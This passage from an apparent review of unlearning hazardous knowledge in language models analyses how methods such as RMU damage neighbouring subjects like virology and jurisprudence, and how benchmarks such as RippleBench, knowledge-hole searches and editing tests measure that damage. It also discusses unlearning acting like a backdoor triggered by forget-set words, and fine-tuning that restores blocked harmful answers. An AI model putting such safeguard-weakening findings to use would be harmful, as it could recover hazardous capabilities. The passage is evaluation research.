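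Virology supplies only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, so its fall of 29.5 points lowers a score averaged over all questions by only about a third of a point. In their launch announcement, Li and colleagues described MMLU accuracy after CUT as "nearly untouched", which was fair for the average. Their paper was more careful, and listed introductory virology and computer security among the fields that CUT had damaged.

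The later version has results for RMU on three models, including Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral. It also allows a comparison with the target. The share of the margin lost is in brackets.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 (84%) | 75.3 → 30.7 (89%) | 74.8 → 34.0 (82%) |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 (97%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (all) | 50.0 → 34.3 (63%) |
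| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 (11%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (8%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (2%) |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 (50%) | 84.0 → 46.0 (64%) | 80.0 → 58.0 (40%) |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 (4%) | 63.0 → 57.0 (16%) | 64.0 → 67.0 (none) |
| All 57 subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (4%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (3%) |

In Zephyr and Yi, virology lost a larger share of its margin than the hazardous questions did. The virology test has only 166 questions, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The difference therefore does not prove that RMU reduced virology knowledge more than the hazardous knowledge it targeted, but it does mean that RMU made little or no distinction between them in these two models. Mixtral kept about a third of its virology margin, and its WMDP score also stayed a little higher than the others'.

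The virology section is also an imperfect measure of damage. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included as an upper bound, scored 93.9% on college biology but only 58.2% on virology, probably because some of the virology questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. This low upper bound leaves a narrow range for measuring damage, but a fall from 57% to 22% is too large for bad questions to explain.

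Three older methods, tested only on Zephyr, did less harm to virology than RMU: LLMU left the score at 37.4%, SCRUB at 40.3% and SSD at 38.0%. But they also removed much less of the target knowledge, leaving WMDP biology at 59.5%, 43.8% and 50.2% respectively, and they lowered college biology to between 46.5% and 54.2%. RMU separates hazardous biology from general biology far better than these methods do, but it fails to separate dual-use virology from the rest of virology.

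A WMDP score near 25% may also reflect more than simple ignorance. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained on filtered data, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology. Its evaluations therefore included a subset of 868 questions, left after the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Picking the longest answer requires no knowledge of biology, yet it would beat the unlearned Zephyr by 15 points. One reading is that RMU interferes with how the model processes such questions, as well as with what it knows. If so, the model could fail ordinary virology questions because they look similar, even if the facts behind them are still in its weights.

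### Chemistry, law, economics and physics

The WMDP study did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, but CUT lowered scores on the study's hazardous chemistry questions from 44.2% to 40.5% in Zephyr and from 54.4% to 50.2% in Yi, which is about 15 and 17 questions out of 412. RMU left Zephyr's score unchanged and lowered Yi's by 3.2 points and Mixtral's by half a point. These drops are weak evidence that removing biology or cybersecurity knowledge also affects chemistry.

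Li and colleagues deliberately chose not to unlearn chemistry. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazard, but were unsure that removing this knowledge would improve safety enough to justify the harm to the model's general abilities. This may be because the largest category of questions, 130 of the 412 in the first release, covers general knowledge about hazardous materials and their properties, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary chemistry.

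Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, unlearned biology, cybersecurity and chemistry one after another. With RMU, the overall MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 59.9% in Qwen3-14B and from 60.6% to 26.4% in Llama-3-8B, far more than the one or two points lost in the original study. Including chemistry may have contributed to the larger losses, but so may the repeated rounds of training, the choice of models or the settings, and the results do not separate these causes.

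To see whether the problem was peculiar to hazardous subjects, Li and colleagues also unlearned three ordinary ones from Zephyr. In each trial they scored the subject they meant to remove, related material they meant to keep, and MMLU as a whole, which started at 58.6%. With RMU the results were:

| Subject unlearned | Forgotten material | Related material | All MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
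| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | 45.6 → 41.2 | 55.0 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 54.5 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | 34.6 → 29.2 | 57.1 |

In law, the model was supposed to retain its knowledge of jurisprudence. With CUT in the first release, its jurisprudence score fell even further, from 71.3% to 32.4%, losing 84% of its margin above guessing. With RMU, the score on related material in economics lost only about a fifth of its margin. The physics result is harder to interpret because the model scored less than 10 points above guessing on the related material before unlearning.

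These trials show that the procedure can remove harmless knowledge of a related subject. It removed most knowledge of jurisprudence, which nobody has a safety reason to remove, whereas some of the lost virology knowledge was arguably hazardous. Some of the jurisprudence loss may have been unavoidable, since jurisprudence draws on legal knowledge. The contrast with economics also suggests that the damage depends on the pair of subjects as much as on the method.

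### The missing retain texts

The retain set is a likely cause of the damage to related knowledge. Li and colleagues chose Wikitext to keep the model from relearning what it had lost, but they acknowledged that it gives RMU no precise information about the boundary between what to remove and what to keep.

They had built more specific alternatives. For biology, they sampled general biology papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, they collected GitHub passages with search terms such as "databases" and "operating systems". They released both collections and encouraged others to find methods that could use them.

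The biology collection might not have preserved the model's knowledge of virology even if it had been used in training. Li and colleagues excluded papers containing keywords from the topics of the hazardous questions, which likely removed a good deal of harmless virology too. When they ran the unlearned Yi on these unused retain texts, the activations were about the same size as in the original model, and they took this as a sign that benign knowledge had survived. The filter weakens that evidence, because a collection that leaves out most texts near the boundary between harmless and hazardous biology cannot reveal damage there. Later studies weight the retain set towards topics close to the target, which more directly tests whether such texts protect related knowledge.

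### Newer methods and the old average

Few of the subject scores needed to tell whether anyone has closed the gap since 2024 are available. Most papers on new methods follow WMDP's headline comparison, which pairs a low score on hazardous questions with a high score on MMLU overall. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses MMLU's 57-subject average as a "sanity check" on what a model keeps. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), an earlier paper by Pan and Wang, uses MMLU in the same way to monitor side effects.

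*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that redirects activations while the model runs and preserves overall MMLU accuracy very well. On Zephyr-7B, it lowers the hazardous cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, and MMLU only from 58.90% to 58.05%. However, computer security supplies just 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, so an overall loss of 0.85 points is compatible with almost any outcome in that subject. CUT also had a small effect on Zephyr's average, but lowered its computer security score by 13 points.

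*EvoMU* (2026) has a further weakness because it uses the WMDP biology questions both as its forget set and to measure forgetting. Li and colleagues had assumed that the unlearning method would not see the questions, because they wanted it to generalise from a limited sample of texts to a whole field. A model trained directly against the questions could do badly on them and still know the field. A good MMLU average would then be weak evidence of specificity, since it is unclear how much knowledge the method has removed.

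Pan and Wang's own method in *ICCU* does not change the model's weights. It groups the forget examples, has a language model write a refusal rule for each group, and refuses queries that match a rule. On Qwen3-14B, the version that filters queries before answering refused 96% of hazardous biology questions and 3.3% of MMLU. This low average does not rule out heavy refusal in related subjects. It amounts to about 460 questions, while the virology and college biology sections together have only 310, so a filter could refuse every question in both and still refuse only 3.3% of MMLU. That is a worst case, and nothing suggests that it happened.

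In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested nine unlearning methods on MMLU's college biology and computer security sections. College biology is easier to preserve than virology and had held up well even under CUT, so their comparison doesn't show how virology would fare. More tellingly, they also took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget texts. The correct answer stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 19% relative to the original model for RMU and by 58% for the worst of the nine methods.

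Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Unlearning trains the model to produce disrupted activations whenever the input contains words from the forget set, even when the question is harmless. A larger c in RMU's loss, which pushes the activations harder, made the problem worse. The effect could plausibly explain the virology scores, because a virology exam can hardly avoid such words. It also fits the suspicion that the model still holds the facts. Adding random noise to the activations on retain texts during training recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU, and more than 80% for two of its variants.

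Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, found the same weakness with longer contexts. An RMU model that scored 56.4% on MMLU scored 29.4% when a WMDP question came before each MMLU question. In one example, the model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it produced nonsense when the same question followed a preface containing terms such as "biosecurity". Their method moves activations on forget texts towards nearby activations from retain texts instead of towards a random point. A model trained with this method scored 56.6% on MMLU and 43.0% when the WMDP questions were added.

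That is an improvement the average does not show, though a loss of 13.6 points remains. Ling and colleagues vary the text around a harmless question, whereas the virology section tests knowledge of the neighbouring subject itself. After unlearning, a model could be unaffected by an alarming preface and still be unable to explain how a vaccine works. So far, there is progress on side effects triggered by nearby words, but no comparable evidence that newer methods remove dual-use virology while keeping introductory virology.

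### Whether introductory virology should survive

Li and colleagues treated the loss of virology as a mistake, writing that RMU "unlearns too much". They placed introductory virology much lower on their scale of hazard than expert-level virology. They also argued that some biological knowledge has mainly offensive uses, such as the history of weapons programmes, and that a model could lose it without becoming much worse at biology or at developing countermeasures. If they are right, unlearning could in principle target only that knowledge. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) similarly counts the terms in its test questions, which come from the boundary between general biology and expert virology, as safe knowledge that a model should have. One question asks what cytomegalovirus is.

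The argument for removing basic virology too is that people need it to use advanced virology, and that a model may be able to work out some removed facts from the basic ones it retains. Li and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they targeted precursors to hazardous knowledge. They also targeted research on viral vectors, despite its value for gene therapy, because they thought wide public access to it would bring little benefit and might do harm. Someone who accepts that tradeoff could also accept removing more of virology, particularly if approved researchers can still use the unrestricted model.

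Recent evaluations of capable models give this view some support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material, and says it measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge". On a related test about human pathogens of concern, the Beam model scored 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. If ordinary laboratory skill is part of the risk, a removal that spares it leaves some of that risk in place. But these tests measure practical skill, whereas introductory exams cover textbook facts. The case for removing those facts is much weaker, since they are publicly available.

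Some methods target an even broader range of biology, though no one has argued for doing so. *CRISP* (2025) suppresses SAE features to remove hazardous biology knowledge. In Gemma-2-2B, the features it targets include one for vaccines and immunisation and another for viral infections and medical testing. Patients ask about these topics every day, and restricted access for virology researchers would not help them.

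The disagreement is partly about values, because it depends on how much everyday usefulness a developer should give up to reduce risk. It is also partly about facts, because nobody has established how much a would-be attacker gains from a model's introductory virology once the advanced material is gone. If the gain is small, the case for keeping the introductory material is strong. Even a developer who prefers the stricter line should want to choose which parts of virology to remove. A single score for the subject cannot guide that choice, because it gives equal weight to a question about vaccination and one about laboratory work with a dangerous virus. RippleBench instead ranks its questions by their distance from the target.

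## Tests graded by distance from the target

Pairing WMDP with MMLU divides a model's knowledge into what it should forget and everything else. Rinberg and colleagues object that researchers rarely specify how much the two overlap. The split has no category for a subject like bird flu, which lies somewhere between weapons and ordinary medicine.

A graded test can show how damage changes with distance from the target. If the damage fades quickly, a developer can use a small retain set to protect the closest subjects and worry less about the rest. A small retain set will not cover all the subjects at risk if the damage fades slowly.

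### How RippleBench measures distance

Rinberg and colleagues call the drop in accuracy on a concept c its *knowledge-delta*, Δ(c). *Semantic distance*, d(c, c′), is any non-negative number that expresses how far a concept c′ lies from the target c. It need not behave like distance on a map, and the distance from influenza to vaccination may differ from the distance back. The *ripple effect* is the average loss at each distance:

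R(x) = average of Δ(c′) over all concepts c′ with d(c, c′) = x

The result is a curve that should be high near the target and low far from it. Rinberg and colleagues do not specify its shape in between, because developers will want different trade-offs.

The biology test, RippleBench-Bio, starts from the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. A language model assigned a topic to each question, which gave 584 distinct topics. For each topic, a search system listed the 1,000 English Wikipedia articles with the most similar text. An article's place in that list is its distance from the topic. Language models extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. The finished test has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

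For influenza B virus, the list runs roughly as follows:

| Rank | Relation to influenza B | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Core | Influenza, influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Near or dual-use | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Adjacent | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Same sub-domain | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | General biomedical context | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
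| 500 and above | Unrelated | Lists of films, a cyberattack on the British Library |

How closely an article at a given rank relates to the subject depends on how many articles Wikipedia has about that subject. The article at rank 400 for influenza may still be about influenza, whereas the list for the Hadza people of Tanzania may reach other subjects by rank 50. Words with two meanings can also place unrelated articles near the target. Agent Orange is a herbicide that the US military used, but its nearest neighbours include a punk band's album, the blood orange and the colour orange.

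In a 2026 revision of the study, Rinberg and colleagues plot the main results against the cosine distance between article vectors instead of rank, so the results depend less on how densely Wikipedia covers a subject. This change does not address double meanings. The order of the methods is the same on both scales.

In the revision, 61 paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online tasks, also checked the ranks. Given a topic and two articles, one from the top ten ranks and one from much further down, they picked the closer article 85–97% of the time. When both were far from the topic, they did no better than chance. The ranks can therefore separate near articles from far ones, but the difference between rank 200 and rank 700 may mean very little.

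One article can also be a neighbour of several hazardous topics. The test's 352,961 questions account for about 2.7 million entries, nearly eight each. An article at rank 600 for one topic may be at rank 5 for another, and the unlearning run targets all the topics at once. Near neighbours mixed into the distant ranks would flatten the curve, so some of the apparent long-range damage may be to articles that are close to another topic.

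### Eight methods and their curves

Rinberg and colleagues ran the test on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues had released in 2025. These covered eight unlearning methods, with eight checkpoints (saved stages of the run) for each. All eight methods lowered accuracy on topics far from the target. In most cases the loss shrank gradually with distance but persisted beyond rank 50, where the common-cold viruses fall for influenza B.

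GradDiff and TAR (tamper attack resistance) lowered accuracy the most, by over 25%. TAR trains a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore the removed knowledge. Representation rerouting and PB&J kept accuracy close to the original on tests far from the target. Representation rerouting sends activations on hazardous texts to unrelated directions, while PB&J projects them.

These differences don't show which method is most specific. GradDiff and TAR also suppressed the target most strongly, and the study compares finished checkpoints without matching them for the amount of forgetting. A run of GradDiff that suppressed the target less might have done much less harm to knowledge far from it.

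The curves also changed during training. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily across checkpoints. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one with no knowledge of the subject, accuracy dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered. It also fell steeply and partly recovered with GradDiff. The same method may therefore cause a different pattern of damage depending on when training stops.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to find out whether the curves were specific to Llama. The curves were nearly identical across models, so the researchers conclude that the curve depends mainly on the method rather than the model. The evidence is stronger for ELM, which they ran on all four models, than for RMU, which they list for only Llama and Zephyr.

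The correct answer is B or C in 82% of the questions and A in only 10%. This imbalance can skew the comparison if either model tends to pick one letter, although Rinberg and colleagues reason that it cannot, because both models face the same questions. A badly damaged model that always answered C would score 44%, and one that always answered A would score 10%, but neither score would reflect any knowledge.

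### The questions next door

The same test also showed the opposite failure. Models that seemed to have forgotten the WMDP questions still did much better on the nearest Wikipedia topics than on the questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suspect that the methods suppress specific wordings more than the underlying concepts. The gap is smaller on the cosine scale, because ranks exaggerate small differences close to the target.

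The paper rules out a fault in the test because Mechanical Turk workers found the generated questions about equally answerable at every distance. But that comparison did not include the WMDP questions, which were written by experts and require more specialised knowledge than an encyclopedia article usually contains. A model could lose specialist knowledge about a virus and still keep the encyclopedia's facts about it.

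Whether the gap is a failure depends on the neighbour. The nearest article to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about anthrax as a weapon, and a developer would want that knowledge removed too. The nearest article to horizontal gene transfer is about homologous recombination, a standard topic in genetics courses. If the model can still answer questions about recombination, the method has been specific. An average over all the nearest neighbours combines both cases.

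The model's retained knowledge of neighbouring topics is hard to reconcile with the MMLU results, in which RMU reduced accuracy on introductory virology to chance. Part of the explanation may be that RippleBench's starting points include toxins, gene editing and laboratory safety, so the average for topics nearest the target covers much besides virology. A curve for the virology topics alone would be more useful for the medical student's case.

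### One hundred forget sets

RippleBench varies the method but keeps the target fixed, while Su and colleagues varied both. They split Wikipedia articles into passages, grouped the passages by similarity into ten clusters, and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They then ran unlearning separately on each of the 100 sets.

After each run, the researchers tested the model on three groups of passages, which were the forget set, other passages from the same cluster, and passages from the other clusters. They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three algorithms, gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and UNDIAL. NPO treats the forget texts as responses to avoid, and UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

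In all six combinations, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on the same cluster and least on the others. The multiple-choice check covered only Llama under gradient ascent:

| Passages | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Accuracy, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4 → 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 57.9 → 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Distant domains | 2.42 | 59.0 → 56.2 | 2.9 |

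The paper's accuracy table lists slightly lower perplexity ratios (4.97, 3.49 and 2.31), in the same order.

The damage looks large when measured by perplexity, and it looks smaller for domains further from the target. On the logarithmic scale of ρ, which compares damage with forgetting, the average ratios are about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for distant ones. In accuracy, however, the forget set lost far more than the rest, while the same-domain and distant losses differ by only 0.7 points. These results are decent evidence that the target is affected most, but weak evidence that near subjects are affected more than far ones.

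The difference may arise because perplexity is sensitive to style and all the passages are encyclopedic prose. Gradient ascent had no retain term here, which may have increased the losses outside the forget set.

The run also removed little of the target knowledge. The model still correctly answered 52.1% of the questions on the forget set, most of what it could answer before. A developer who needed near-complete forgetting would have to push the removal further, and the other layers would probably lose more. NPO and UNDIAL did little harm to other subjects, but their perplexity ratios on the forget set were only 1.05 to 1.65, compared with 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen.

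The effects also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Some forget sets caused damage well outside their own cluster, and some clusters were damaged by unlearning in many others. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine the loss, and Su and colleagues then trained a predictor that also uses other features of the texts.

Other studies find the same decline when they measure distance inside the model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after unlearning, and reports that the wording changed more on retained examples whose representations lay close to the forget set. *GONE* (2026) sorted retained facts by the cosine between their representations and those of the forgotten facts, and found a 10% gap in answer probability between the closest and most distant quarters. That comparison uses probabilities after unlearning, so some of the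 gap may have existed beforehand.

### Looking for holes

A fixed set of questions can reveal damage only in the areas it covers. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko and colleagues instead searched for questions that expose damage. They define a *knowledge hole* as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget set. The last condition excludes intended forgetting.

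Ko and colleagues searched for questions in two ways. For *adjacent* questions, a language model took keywords from the forget texts and wrote harmless questions about them. If a forget text described mixing dangerous chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. For *latent* questions, they trained another language model by reinforcement learning, giving it the highest reward when it wrote a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish. They kept the questions that earned the highest reward.

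A filter then removed questions that were invalid or answerable from the forget texts. For RMU, whose forget texts were biology papers, this reduced the adjacent questions from 1,000 to 105, probably because those papers contain so much ordinary biology.

Three further methods instead targeted 50 harmful exchanges on subjects such as drugs and weapons. All three use gradient ascent or something close to it. GAKL adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set, LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts, and NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on retain texts. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. MT-Bench, a standard test of open-ended answers, uses a similar scale.

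| Method | Adjacent questions | Adjacent answers graded 1 | Latent questions | MMLU, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 |

According to the abstract, up to 98.7% of the test questions drew irrelevant or nonsensical answers. That figure comes from the latent questions for RMU, where 74 of 75 answers got the lowest grade. The search kept those questions because they produced gibberish, so the figure shows that holes exist but not how often a user would encounter one.

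The adjacent questions are better evidence of how often failures occur, because nobody selected them for producing failures. Under RMU, 48 of the 105 answers got the lowest grade, while the MMLU score fell by about one point. The score on ARC-easy, a school science test, fell by a tenth of a point, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change. The standard tests showed the damage from gradient-based methods more clearly. LLMU's drop of 1.6 on MT-Bench was large enough to be a clear warning.

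MMLU questions are answered with a single letter and the adjacent questions with a paragraph, so the format could explain some of the contrast. It can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench also requires full answers and RMU lowered that score by only 0.3. Both the format and how close the subject is to the target seem to matter.

The RMU model produced a string of disconnected words when asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. The GAKL model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. A model that had only lost the facts could still write a grammatical wrong answer or reply "I don't know", so these answers suggest a different problem. They fit the backdoor explanation of Dang and colleagues, in which words from the forget set disrupt the model's processing, but they don't show whether the facts are still in the weights.

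RMU's latent holes were mostly about virology, vaccines, diagnostics and treatment, while the other methods had holes in cooking, law, mythology and entertainment. Some of that variety may come from where the search started, because for the other methods it began partly from TruthfulQA, which covers everyday subjects. But the search for RMU's holes began partly from questions on general Wikipedia articles and still ended up in virology. This is fair evidence that RMU's damage stays closer to its target, although the two groups of methods also differed in base model and forget set.

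### The cost of the last few per cent

A smaller result in the same study is more useful to a developer than the headline figure. Ko and colleagues trained the three gradient-based methods until none of the answers on the forget set was harmful. For LLMU, they also tested two earlier checkpoints:

| Training step | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 6.5 |
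| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 5.1 |

By step 600, LLMU had removed nearly all the harmful answers and barely lowered the score on adjacent questions. Removing the last 4% halved the remaining score. With only 50 harmful prompts, 4% is about two answers, so most of the measured damage came from training until no harmful answers were left. The search could already find latent holes at step 400, when their average grade was 1.7, but they were presumably rarer then.

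The size of the damage also varied between runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times, updating all the weights instead of a small added set, and the adjacent score fell from 7.3 to 5.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. The drop appeared with each of three grading models.

The holes were hard to repair. Further training on the questions the search had found brought the adjacent score back above 7. But harmful answers returned in 10% of cases with one training objective and 90% with another, and a new search found new holes. In a different attempt, Ko and colleagues added the failed questions to the retain set and reran the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the adjacent score was 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and the latent score never rose above 1.2.

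If LLMU had thoroughly erased the original knowledge, a short round of training on harmless questions would probably not have revived so many harmful answers. The 90% figure therefore suggests that LLMU mostly blocked access to that knowledge, and that its holes were also caused by blocked access. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that take both images and text, though its questions mainly test text.

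### What distance leaves out

Each design is good at finding a different kind of damage. RippleBench can locate a loss in a named subject and show how far it extends, but it depends on Wikipedia's coverage, and its multiple-choice questions would miss the garbled replies that Ko and colleagues found. The 100 forget sets of Su and colleagues can show whether a pattern holds across targets, unlike a test built around hazardous biology. However, their layers are broad, and "distant" covers nine clusters at once. The search for holes can uncover failures no one would have thought to test for, but its latent questions cannot provide a rate or a curve.

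All three compare the altered model with the original. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a stricter reference, a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. That model will also do somewhat worse on examples close to the missing ones, so only losses beyond its own count as collateral. Even by that standard, several unlearning methods did worst on examples near the forget set. Nobody has retrained a large language model for each point on RippleBench's curve, so its losses include an unknown share that any removal would have caused.

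The boundary of the target is also uncertain. When Peleg and colleagues replaced an existing test with a broader one of their own, every method looked worse at both forgetting the target and retaining other knowledge. They also found it hard to draw an exact line between questions on the topic and the closest questions the model should still be able to answer.

The main limitation for nested concepts is that a single distance doesn't distinguish between kinds of neighbour. The ten articles closest to influenza B virus include its parent, influenza, and its sibling, influenza A virus. The geometry of concept vectors suggests that a parent should lose more than a sibling, but a distance curve cannot test that prediction because it averages the two together.

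## Tests built on explicit links between facts and categories

A similarity ranking like RippleBench's does not show whether a concept is the target's parent or its sibling. Researchers can record this difference by writing down how each fact relates to the target, for example that one virus belongs to a certain family or that one person is another's mother. They can then use these links to work out in advance which answers should change after an intervention and which should not.

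### Changing one fact and checking its relatives

Such tests began in *knowledge editing*, which replaces a fact in a trained model instead of removing it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits with six kinds of follow-up question. The answers should change for four kinds and stay the same for the other two. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should name Prince as Nicholas's sibling, and should name Nicholas when asked about Prince's siblings using his full name. It should also still name his real sibling, Tyka Nelson, and correctly identify his mother.

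Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. In GPT-2, an early model, three editing methods got 27–39% of the logical consequences right. They preserved only 34–39% of the other facts about the same subject, which should not have changed. Larger models did better, and stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best overall. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes later research as divided between spreading wanted changes to related facts and limiting unwanted ones.

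Categories are the subject of a second benchmark. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, move an item into a new category and check whether its properties follow. If a cobra becomes a dog, it should bark and play fetch, while anything true of both snakes and dogs should stay true of it. With P(c) for the properties of category c, they score accuracy on two sets:

consistency: properties in P(dog) but not in P(snake)

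invariance: properties in both P(dog) and P(snake)

Guessing would score roughly 0.25. In Llama-2 7B, the editing method ROME scored 0.43 on consistency and 0.76 on invariance, while people asked to imagine the same changes scored 0.86 and 0.91. ROME's edits succeeded 78% of the time, so the model usually learned the new label, but it often did not learn what the label implies. All of TAXI's property questions are about the item that moved, so they cannot show whether the model still treats a python as a snake after the cobra is reclassified.

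### Broader and narrower facts

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare editing with unlearning at three levels of a hierarchy. For the DNA double helix, a root question is about what it is, an intermediate question about how it changed molecular biology, and a leaf question about how it affected a particular field, such as forensic science. The questions are all about one discovery and differ in how general they are, so the root is not a parent concept as "animal" is to "bird".

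The main experiments used one editing method, AlphaEdit, and one unlearning method, ReLearn, on 13 models with 1 to 10,000 training examples. Both methods trained the model towards a replacement fact, such as 1955 instead of 1953 for the discovery of the double helix. Luo and colleagues conclude that editing over-spreads, changing related facts it should leave alone, while unlearning under-spreads and fails to remove some related facts. In open-ended answers, they report over-spreading of 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and under-forgetting of 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning. In one case of over-spreading, changing the date for DNA also changed a date for RNA.

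The multiple-choice evidence for this contrast is weaker, because identical behaviour would support both halves of the conclusion. Luo and colleagues measure accuracy on related questions, but they count wrong answers as over-spreading after an edit and correct answers as under-spreading after unlearning. A model that answered 75% of the related questions correctly in both cases would have 25% over-spreading after the edit and 75% under-spreading after unlearning.

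The detailed scores also suggest a simpler explanation. After ReLearn, Llama-3-8B scored 16.67% on the biology questions at all three levels and with every amount of training, so the unlearning had too little effect on its target to spread to related facts. AlphaEdit sometimes had the opposite problem. With one training example on an intermediate biology fact, Mistral Small scored 73.4% on MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, but with ten it scored 24.5%, about the level of guessing. A model this damaged will get related facts wrong at every level of the hierarchy.

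The study is also inconsistent about where edits over-spread most, which is at the higher levels according to the introduction and at the lower levels according to the results section. Luo and colleagues more consistently find that narrow facts are easier to change than broad ones. With MEND, another editing method, accuracy in biology after 1,000 examples was 46.2% at the leaf level and 38.9% at the root. However, most of that gap already existed after one example (42.1% and 35.2%), so the leaf questions may have been easier.

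### Removing a fact from a graph

*GONE* applies the idea to real facts that a model learned in its main training run. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). The triples form a *knowledge graph*, in which relations link people, places and things. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday associations.

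A model that has lost the Einstein fact should also fail when the question uses other words, runs in reverse or needs a chain of two or three facts. The *Knowledge Connectivity Score* (KCS) covers all of these indirect questions:

KCS = average over indirect questions of R(model's answer, correct answer)

R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. The score measures how much of the target can still be retrieved, so a successful removal should lower it. NPO lowered it by 0.18, and the study's own method, Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS), lowered it by 0.52.

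NEDS adds a second term to the NPO loss. If x is a question about the target and y its answer, training minimises

L = −log σ(−β·Δ) + λ · Σ CE(neighbour)

Δ = log p_new(y|x) − log p_old(y|x)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and λ are positive settings. The first term falls as the model gives the target answer a lower probability than it originally did. The second is ordinary cross-entropy on up to ten *anchors*, which are facts close to the target in the graph and similar in meaning, and it rewards the model for still answering them correctly.

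The argument for anchors rests on a lower bound. Suppose that a change Δθ in the weights moves the target's representation z₁ by Δz₁. Under smoothness assumptions, a neighbour's representation z₂ moves by

|Δz₂| ≥ |Δz₁| − K·|z₂ − z₁|·|Δθ|

where K limits how sharply the model's response to a weight change can vary between nearby inputs. If the two representations are close enough, the right-hand side is positive and the neighbour has to move. The bound holds with or without anchors. Training on anchors can therefore keep the neighbours' answers correct, but it cannot hold the closest representations still.

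These are the results for Llama-3-8B on the Wikidata facts, with forgetting scored from 0 (the full answer remains) to 1 (none of it remains):

| Method | Direct question | Reversed | Chained | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
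| Prompt telling the model to refuse | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

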